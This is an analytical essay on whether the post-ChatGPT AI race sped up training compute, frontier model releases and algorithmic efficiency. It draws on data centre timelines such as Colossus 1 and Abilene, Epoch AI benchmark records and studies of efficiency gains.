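OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about three months before it released ChatGPT, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model. The race therefore cannot explain how much compute GPT-4 used, or most of what the model could do. Epoch AI charts models by release date, so GPT-4 appears in March 2023, three and a half months after the race began. This is the main reason the compute record seems to accelerate after ChatGPT's release.

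Moving only GPT-4 back to August 2022 would create the opposite error, making growth before the race look too fast. The other models would stay at their release dates because most developers don't disclose when they finished training a model. It is better to leave every model at its release date and test for a later break.

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 after August 2022. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a version from 16 December 2022 for a biology olympiad exam and versions from 23 February and 1 March 2023 for the other exams. It also used lessons from ChatGPT in tuning the model, so ChatGPT partly shaped people's experience of GPT-4. But tuning with human feedback did not raise the model's exam results, so August 2022 is still the better date to use for its abilities.

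### How long each stage takes

A company that decides to train a bigger model may have to raise money, order chips, build or rent a data centre and find electricity for it. Its researchers then need time for experiments, the final run, and tuning and testing. Several of these stages have documented lengths:

| Stage | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Northern Virginia | Two years, later up to seven |
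| Construction | Land clearing to first working building, Abilene | 16 months |
| Chip installation | First racks to first working building, Abilene | About 3 months |
| Experiments | GPT-3.5 to the end of GPT-4's training | About 6 months |
| Final run | GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | 3 to 5 months |
| Tuning and testing | GPT-4 | About 7 months |

Adding up the column would greatly exaggerate the delay, because companies work on several stages at once. Work can even begin before the funding is announced. Crusoe, the company that built the Abilene data centre in Texas, had been at work for about four months when its law firm, Paul Hastings (2024), announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to fund the first two buildings.

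Power is often the slowest stage. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven between 2022 and 2024, as requests from data centres multiplied. Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. Some developers planned their own gas plants instead, but the wait for the most common type of turbine also grew to as long as seven years. The race thus made some delays longer, because so many companies wanted electricity at once.

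The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Epoch AI estimates many of these dates from satellite images and normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, so individual dates can be wrong by months.

Companies wait longer for chips when chips are scarce. Chip sales surged during 2023, so many companies that decided to spend more at the start of the race had received chips by the end of that year.

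The research stages are harder to observe from outside. OpenAI described GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, as a "test run" of the system it later used for GPT-4. The website LifeArchitect.ai dates the start of GPT-4's final run to May 2022 but gives no source for the date. That start date would make the run about three months long. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days.

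Developers have some choice over how long they test a model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for GPT-4's flaws in August 2022, and ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. It said the risk of a race was one reason it spent six months on safety work. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce how much the launch sped up competition, but OpenAI released the model anyway. A developer in more of a hurry could have saved months by shortening this stage, without buying more chips.

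### Microsoft's investments in OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that over the previous two years it had rebuilt all its systems for training models and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud division. If that work began in spring 2021, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 17 months later and released it after two years. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI came about three years before GPT-4 finished training, but that is too long to count as the delay for one model because GPT-3 came out in between.

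Microsoft's January 2023 deal with OpenAI, made during the race, promised OpenAI more supercomputers. Twenty-five months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used far more compute than GPT-4. No evidence links the January money to that training run, but the chips suggest a link to spending during the race. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on H100s, which Nvidia began to sell in volume only around the time ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft must have received most or all of them after the race began.

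Both intervals are about two years, even though OpenAI already had a partner with data centres, money and experience of building supercomputers.

### Colossus 1 and Abilene

xAI shows how fast a new competitor could move. Musk announced the company in July 2023. For its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI put 100,000 H100s into a disused factory instead of waiting for a new building, and by its own account it had the site running in 122 days. Colossus 1 opened in the summer of 2024, and in February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained there. That was about eleven months after work on the site began and 19 months after Musk announced the company. For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI projected 12 months from the start of construction to one gigawatt, the fastest time in Epoch's 2025 list.

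Renting a finished site can be even faster. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts reported that xAI was handing over Colossus 1, a large data centre, to Anthropic.

The Abilene site took much longer to lead to a model. It is the first part of Stargate, the data centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and several are estimates:

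| Event | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | May 2024 | 18 |
| Building 1 in operation | September 2025 | 34 |
| Building 2 in operation | December 2025 | 37 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41 |
| Buildings 3 and 4 in operation | May 2026 | 42 |
| Buildings 5 and 6 in operation | September 2026 | 45 |
| Buildings 7 and 8 in operation | November 2026 | 47 |

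Counting from the Stargate announcement would make the delay look about eight months shorter. Construction had already begun by then, under an earlier plan for Oracle to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use (Data Center Dynamics, *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*).

The project also had a head start on power. According to Abilene's development corporation (DCOA, 2025), the site's owner, Lancium, came to the city in 2021 and had a 200-megawatt substation there by 2022. The substation was later expanded, which gave it enough capacity for the first two buildings. Without this head start, the delay could have been years longer. Some of the infrastructure for a project in the chatbot race was therefore in place before ChatGPT came out.

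Even so, the work ran late. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to power up the first two buildings in the first half of that year and complete the other six in mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025). The delays may have been longer than the table suggests, because Cleanview found that buildings 3 and 4 were still not online in June 2026. Amazon began building a site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, around the same time as Abilene and connected it to the ordinary grid. Cleanview estimates that the Indiana site passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that capacity.

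According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. That was 23 months after land clearing began. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had trained the model at Abilene. Only about 200 megawatts were running there at the time, a quarter of the finished site's computing capacity, so GPT-5.5 shows little of what the whole investment can do. OpenAI may have done part of the training elsewhere. If it used Abilene only for reinforcement learning, the site has not yet produced a base model, and the delay is longer than 23 months.

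OpenAI also moved to new chips gradually. According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on both H100-generation chips and the newer GB200 systems. Two months later, it released GPT-5.3 Codex, which it had trained entirely on GB200 systems.

Grok 3 came out six or seven months after Colossus 1 opened, and GPT-5.5 came out seven months after the first Abilene building started operating. Construction times differed much more. xAI took four months to build in an existing factory, while Crusoe took 16 months to build on empty land.

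### When race-driven spending could first show up

Suppose a developer decided in January 2023 to respond to ChatGPT. The table gives a rough release window for each kind of response. It assumes that the final training run takes three to five months and that tuning and testing take two to seven months. The low figure is a guess for a developer in a hurry, and the high one is how long GPT-4 took. Where a response needs new hardware, the table adds six months to a year to buy and install chips, or 12 to 16 months to finish the first building of a new data centre and install its chips.

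| Response | Time to release | Release window |
|---|---|---|
| Release an existing model | A few weeks to 7 months | February to August 2023 |
| Train a new model on existing chips | 5 to 12 months | June 2023 to January 2024 |
| Train on new chips in an existing building | 11 to 24 months | December 2023 to January 2025 |
| Train in a new data centre | 17 to 28 months | June 2024 to May 2025 |

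Google's actions fit the quicker responses in the table. It announced Bard, which ran on an existing model, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Gemini Ultra followed a year after Google began moving staff, which is about the time listed for a new model on existing chips. Its training compute was close to the earlier trend.

New spending could therefore have affected released models from about December 2023, but more likely during 2024. Models from new data centres should have followed between mid-2024 and mid-2025. These dates assume spending decisions made in January 2023, and few companies made their largest commitments that early. Land clearing at Abilene began 18 months after ChatGPT came out, and GPT-5.5 was released almost a year after mid-2025. A break in November 2022 would be at least a year too early to reflect race-driven spending on computing power.

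The two kinds of response should also affect the trend differently. A company can move its chips from experiments to one large run, or cut seven months of testing to two, but it can't repeat the gain with every new model. At 4x growth a year, releasing every model five months earlier raises the record by a factor of 1.8, a level shift that leaves the growth rate unchanged. New data centres take longer, but companies can keep adding them, which could raise the growth rate for as long as the money, chips and electricity last.

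### Why a gradual effect is hard to detect

Suppose training compute would have grown 4x a year without the race, and that the race eventually doubles this to 8x. The table compares two ways this could happen. In the sharp case, growth doubles as soon as ChatGPT comes out. In the gradual case, nothing changes until December 2023, and growth then rises steadily (on a logarithmic scale) for 18 months until it reaches 8x. Each figure is the ratio to the old trend:

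| Start of December | Sharp change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 4.8 |

Two years into the race, compute is four times the old trend in the sharp case but only 26% above it in the gradual case. If a typical model is within a factor of 2.5 of the trend, as in the earlier power calculation, a 26% gap is too small to detect. In the gradual case, the gap does not approach a factor of 2.5 until the end of 2025.

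Choosing November 2022 as the break date would make the effect look smaller still. By December 2024, growth in the gradual case has reached about 6.3x a year, but its average since ChatGPT's release is only 4.5x, because the first year was no faster than before. A researcher could easily conclude that the race had changed nothing. If the researcher instead fitted a line with one bend and let the data determine the date, the bend would probably fall near the middle of the rise, which in this example is September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1. In series that measure ability, an effect of race-driven spending could then look just like an effect of reasoning models. On the estimates above, only about nine months separate the earliest likely effect of that spending from o1's release.

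Real delays also differ between companies, which spreads the change out further. Colossus 1 led to a released model in early 2025, and Abilene led to one in spring 2026. Another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, had no working capacity in spring 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that it will be finished in the last quarter of 2028. On that schedule, data centres planned during the race will still be opening six years after ChatGPT's release. Public estimates of training compute have also become scarce since mid-2025, just when such an effect should have become large enough to measure.

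## How often leading models were released

The race should have affected release dates well before it affected training compute, because a developer can launch a model months earlier without buying more chips. Whether releases sped up depends on which ones are counted. Record-setting models, those that scored higher than every earlier model, have come out much more often since early 2024. The release rate for all notable models, many of them small, has changed far less, as has the time between a single developer's main models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

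### All notable models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, counts the notable models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 78 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 95 |

The total rose 31% in 2023, the first full year of the race, then fell for two years. In 2025 it was only 4% higher than in 2022. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts long-run growth at 12% a year since 2010, though it counts a narrower set of models. At that rate, the total would have risen from 91 in 2022 to about 128 in 2025.

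Some of the shortfall is probably an artefact, because many small models qualify as notable only some time after release, and Epoch keeps adding older models. Fudan University gives an earlier count of 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The total for that year is now 98. Other countries are very unlikely to account for the remaining 43, since the United States and China produced 80 of the 95 models in 2025. The 2025 figures are also unsettled, as the full chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, but Stanford HAI's web page for it gives 59 and 35.

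The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI counted only distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, counted as one. Under that rule, it found 70 notable models for 2023, compared with Stanford's 119, although later additions to the database may explain part of the difference. OpenAI alone had 19 notable models in 2025. A September 2026 table of benchmark results from Epoch AI dates GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano to the same day in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro to two months later. A company can therefore add several entries to a list by selling versions of one model, without improving its best model each time.

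### Gaps between a company's main models

Counting only whole-numbered versions avoids most of these small updates. The gaps below use the release dates in several of Epoch's tables, except for GPT-3 and PaLM, which Epoch dates by their announcements:

| Developer | Models | Months apart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 28.8 |
| Google | PaLM to PaLM 2 | 13.4 |
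| Google | PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3 | 11.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 | 7.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 4 | 14.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 to Claude 5 | 12.6 |

OpenAI's gap between releases shortened by only 14%. Google replaced PaLM 2 within seven months in 2023, but this looks like a single hurried launch because it then went back to about a year between versions. Anthropic has no gap from before the race to compare, and its later gaps are longer than its first.

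Epoch AI dates GPT-3 to 28 May 2020, which makes the wait for GPT-4 more than 33 months. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives only 29 months. If that were right, OpenAI's gap would not have shortened at all.

Version numbers are a poor measure of progress, however. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 used almost 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4. Companies also release far more versions between whole numbers than they used to. OpenAI took 21 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. After GPT-5, it released versions 5.1 to 5.6 in eleven months, or one every eight weeks. The average gap between versions of Anthropic's Opus model fell from three months in 2025 to two months in 2026.

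Segreto counted the main releases of seven developers and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. This is a clear increase, but the count starts in March 2023, so it has no baseline from before the race. The largest yearly jump came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. New entrants also added to the increase, since one of the seven, xAI, had not released a model when the count began.

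SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that two developers were releasing models faster and three were not. The analysis tested a suggestion by the academic Ethan Mollick that companies would release models faster if AI had begun to help them build its successors, and that this was already visible at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Mollick is right, faster releases in 2026 have a cause besides competition.

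### Releases that set a record

Epoch's combined benchmark index, the ECI, can be used to count only the models that beat all earlier ones. The September 2026 table covers models released since the start of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a December 2025 table that goes back to December 2021. Scores differ slightly between the two tables, so the figures below use the older table for 2022 and 2023 and the newer one for later years. The last column leaves out any model that scored less than one point above the previous record counted.

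| Year | Records | Total gain | Average gain | Median gain | Records by at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 6 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 2025 | 7 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 2026, to 1 September | 4 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3 |

Models did not set records more often when the race began. Four set records in the twelve months before ChatGPT's release, counting DeepMind's Gopher, which qualifies only because the older table starts with it. One model, GPT-4, set a record in the next twelve months, followed by five models and then seven in the two twelve-month periods after that. The increase began in February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. If gains of less than a point are ignored, the rate rose once and then stayed level.

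GPT-4 led for 352 days. Epoch AI found that none of the 17 models that led after it, until June 2026, lasted a third as long, and that their median lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4's long lead may not have been unusual for its time, because in the older table GPT-3.5 led for 364 days before it. But Epoch thinks long leads before 2023 are unlikely, and GPT-3.5's score is uncertain enough that Google's PaLM may have been ahead for much of that year.

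The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the short leads as a sign of fiercer competition and says the jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller. The average gain fell between 2024 and 2025. But two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, account for 12.7 of the 16.5 points gained in 2024, and the other four records that year averaged about one point. The median gain rose in 2025, and apart from those two models, there is no sign that gains shrank as records became more frequent. More records did not mean more progress either, since 2025 had one more record than 2024 but a smaller total gain.

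Competition also explains fewer of the short leads than one might expect from the number of leading models. OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records since GPT-4, including GPT-4 itself, and in eight cases it beat its own previous record. If consecutive records by the same company count as one lead, OpenAI led for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025. Anthropic set three records and Google two. Chinese developers and new entrants such as xAI added to the total number of releases but set no records.

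Many of these records are too close to be certain. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for each score was more than six points wide. In the data for Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By September, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead and counted as a record. The 2026 total has also risen since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in mid-November, although Epoch had changed how it calculates scores earlier that month.

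### Models that the public could not use

Part of the change since ChatGPT is that the models that set records have been products people could use. Google and DeepMind announced Gopher, GLaM, Chinchilla and PaLM within 117 days, between December 2021 and April 2022, and Microsoft and Nvidia presented Megatron-Turing NLG in the same period. Epoch AI labels all five "Unreleased". Researchers could read about them, but the public could not use them. GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG set records in the older table, so a count of public products would miss much of what happened in the year before ChatGPT.

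This change in policy made progress more visible. It is harder to establish how much sooner the change brought models to the public, because companies rarely disclose when training ends. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and Google had its LaMDA chatbot for more than a year before it announced Bard. Such delays could continue even with frequent releases, since a company could release a model every two months and still hold each one for seven. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Some systems still stay private, at least at first. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased.

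A shorter holding time moves the public record forward only once. Suppose developers' best finished models improve by *b* points a year, and the public gets each model after a holding time of *h* years. The public record at time *t* is then

*P*(*t*) = *a* + *b*·(*t* − *h*)

where *a* is a constant. If *h* stays the same, the public record improves at the same rate as the private one, only later. If *h* is changing, the public record grows at *b*·(1 − *h*′), where *h*′ is the change in *h* per year. For example, if the holding time falls from seven months to one month over a year, *h*′ is −0.5 and the public record grows 1.5 times as fast during that year. Afterwards growth returns to *b*, with the record six months further ahead than it would otherwise have been. At six points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, that is a gain of three points. A company cannot repeat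 it, because the holding time cannot fall below zero.

More frequent records also bring only a one-time gain. Going from a new record every 352 days to one every seven weeks could advance the public record by about five months at most, even if private models improved steadily. The true effect was probably smaller, because the model that overtook GPT-4 was barely better and rivals spent most of GPT-4's lead catching up with it.

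### Models above fixed compute thresholds

Another way to leave out small models is to count only those trained with more than a set amount of compute. GPT-4 was the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

| Threshold | Models above it | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 | May 2025 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | Mid-2025 |
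| 10²⁶ FLOP | First was Grok 3 | February 2025 |

Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* had earlier counted only 81 models above 10²³ FLOP. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 33 models came from twelve developers, including ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China. Renaming affects this count less than it would affect a list of releases, because Epoch AI does not count variants of the same base model separately.

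Small errors in the estimates can still change the totals. Six of the 33 models are within 20% of the 10²⁵ threshold, and Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The most direct calculation for Inflection-2.5 gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but Epoch included the model on the assumption that it used at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. The same list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, but Epoch later raised that estimate to 2.1 × 10²⁶, above the next threshold.

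More importantly, these counts would have risen quickly even if nothing had sped up. If the largest training run grows 4x a year, a threshold that only the largest model can pass today is one-sixteenth of the record two years later, and many more developers can reach it. Epoch AI avoided this problem with a threshold that moves with the record, counting notable models that used more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. The median since 2010 is only three a year, with a weak upward trend of 11% a year. The number rose rapidly from 2019 to 2024, so the frontier became more crowded, but the rise began more than two years before the race.

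## Efficiency gains from better training methods

Growth in training compute doesn't capture all progress, because developers also keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose the compute needed for a certain test score falls to a third of its previous level each year. A training run next year will then perform like a run three times as large that uses today's methods. If developers also increase actual compute 4x a year, the two gains multiply and their effective compute grows 12x a year.

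Faster growth in efficiency would speed up AI progress but would not appear in figures for training compute. The race could plausibly have caused it, since companies now spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. But efficiency is much harder to measure than compute, because measuring it requires comparing a real training run with a hypothetical one that uses old methods at the new scale. Researchers disagree about the rate mostly because they make different assumptions about the hypothetical run.

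### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose size and amount of training data were known and which had a score on one of three standard sets of text. The score was the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Most scores came from published papers, but the researchers tested 25 models themselves.

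They started from a formula that relates loss to the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The loss falls as the model gets larger or is trained on more text. Ho and colleagues then let *N* and *D* count for more each year, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015. This yearly increase is the rate of algorithmic progress. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each one predicted models left out of the fit.

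*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a preferred estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The paper's conference version gives a wider interval of around 2 to 22 months.

If these rates held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so most of the improvement came from bigger training runs. In a separate calculation, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

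They also tested whether progress had sped up, by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff, which they set in turn at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that the test could easily miss a smaller one. The latest cutoff is almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and the data end in 2023.

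### The Transformer and Chinchilla

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that two changes explained most of the efficiency gain, even though a steady yearly rate suggests a steady stream of inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, swapping one modern component of a model for its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Multiplying all the separate reductions, including the Transformer's, gave 21.7x. When they tested the changes together, the reduction was only 7.9x, because the improvements overlap.

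These were very small models, and the results changed with size. The researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced in language work. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold reduction in compute from switching to an early form of the Transformer.

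The other large change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. GPT-3, from the same year, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times as many of each. The older advice worked well at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but wasted more compute as models grew. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of 2 to 4, and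 Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 for their 2023 case.

Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain at about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that gain, and everything else in the study's count came to 2.6x. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x in the earlier study, but the two figures are broadly comparable given how different the methods were.

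Because efficiency gains depend on scale, their yearly rate depends on the baseline used to measure them. For example, suppose a series of Transformers uses the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, and each model is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year without any new invention, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at about 2x.

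The 63% figure is based on compute growing 4.1x a year. If compute grew 8x a year instead, the same earlier switch from LSTMs would appear to deliver gains of about 105% a year. A researcher looking for an effect of the race could then report that compute growth and algorithmic progress had both accelerated, when only compute growth had.

The 352x figure is shaky. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 of GPT-3's size, so a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large one at 2023 scale. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since almost nobody has tried to scale them well.

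### About sixfold a year on benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency with test scores instead of loss, and arrived at about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability using 38 benchmarks, the method behind the ECI, and assumed that

ability = *k*·ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Estimating *k* requires models of different sizes made with the same methods, and there was enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9, each year.

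The estimated rate depends heavily on *k*. It is 5x a year with LLaMA's value alone, 4x with LLaMA 2's, and 20x with LLaMA 3.1's. If extra compute adds little ability, better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Including the statistical error within each family, the estimates range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues trusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure least but had no good reason to drop it. They also got a higher central estimate, 9x, when they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest ability. They assumed that *k* and the yearly gain are the same at every scale, but the experiments with LSTMs give some reason to doubt this.

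Unlike loss on ordinary text, test scores also reflect training after the pretraining stage, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that would be 2.6x a year. Dividing the sixfold rate by 2.6 leaves 2.3x, about what the older studies found for pretraining. This calculation is rough, and part of the gain from reasoning models comes from using more computation when answering, but it suggests that the sixfold rate may not mean that pretraining methods were improving faster.

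### Catching up with an earlier model

Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* does this for models from 2023 to 2025, using a range of score levels on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median rate across the levels was 16x a year, and the weighted average was 57x. The author's overall estimate was about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

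Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and may know roughly how the leader reached it. Followers can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. If one developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, and another uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model that learns from it and matches its scores, efficiency appears to have risen tenfold. But this calculation leaves out the compute used to train the large model, without which the small one couldn't have existed. Nor does distillation provide a way to train a model better than the teacher with a tenth of the compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate for this sort of reason.

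The results for single score levels vary widely. The compute needed to reach a score of 45 fell at a rate of almost 30,000x a year, based on six models from a seven-month period. For a score of 50, the rate was 2.1x a year, based on two models released five weeks apart.

A critic in the comments argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The post's author removed both models and got the same median and an average of 44x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method was unreliable, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But the critic's own forecast for one score level over the following year implied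 a fall of about 13x, so the two largely agreed that catch-up was fast.

These rates are also hard to use as evidence about the race because the lowest compute so far, like a running maximum, improves faster when more developers are trying. New entrants could therefore have sped up catch-up even if the leaders' methods were improving no faster than before.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Period | What the models had to match | Fall in compute per year |
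|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | Loss, with the gains extrapolated from small models | 2.1x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | Loss, across published models | 2.7x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to late 2025 | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6x |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress* | 2023 to 2025 | Benchmark scores reached earlier | 16x to 57x |

The estimates are higher when they include more sources of efficiency gains. The two based on loss mostly leave out gains made after pretraining, the benchmark estimate includes them, and the catch-up estimate also includes distillation and imitation.

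Ablation studies err in the other direction, because they can only include changes that researchers know about and can test. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. They took a figure of 2x for mixture-of-experts models from other papers, and left out of their total up to 3x for better data and 1.7x for better tokenization because those figures were uncertain. Together these would come to about 5x, nearly enough to close the gap with the 22,000x. The study also covers methods only up to 2023.

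Better data may be the largest omission. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, discusses nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The post offers a guess at the breakdown, with 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the hardware better, 5x from improved learning methods and 8x from better text. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, and together they make 40x over seven years, or 1.7x a year. The post also estimates that learning methods apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

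The post's writer admits to no experience training language models, and a reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists later methods that the ablations missed. One of them, Muon, is an improved procedure for adjusting a model's parameters and is worth about 2x by itself. The reply also points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of their compute, without distillation and despite following the pre-Chinchilla advice. This is good evidence that details nobody has written down can be worth 10x, but because the older model was the more efficient one, it is poor evidence of progress over time.

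People inside the companies estimate larger gains than the ablations show. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods improved efficiency about 4x a year. The forum post suggests that this may reflect double counting. For example, a company's utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, because the larger cluster is harder to run. If its engineers then get utilisation back to 60%, they may record a 1.5x gain from better methods, even though the same gain already appears in the company's training compute.

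### Signs of a break after 2022

Amodei, who was in a position to know, thought the rate had probably risen significantly since 2020, when his team published a figure of 1.68x a year. But that figure and his guess of 4x don't measure the same thing. He said that the older one left out hardware and how efficiently it was used. It also appears to come from a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

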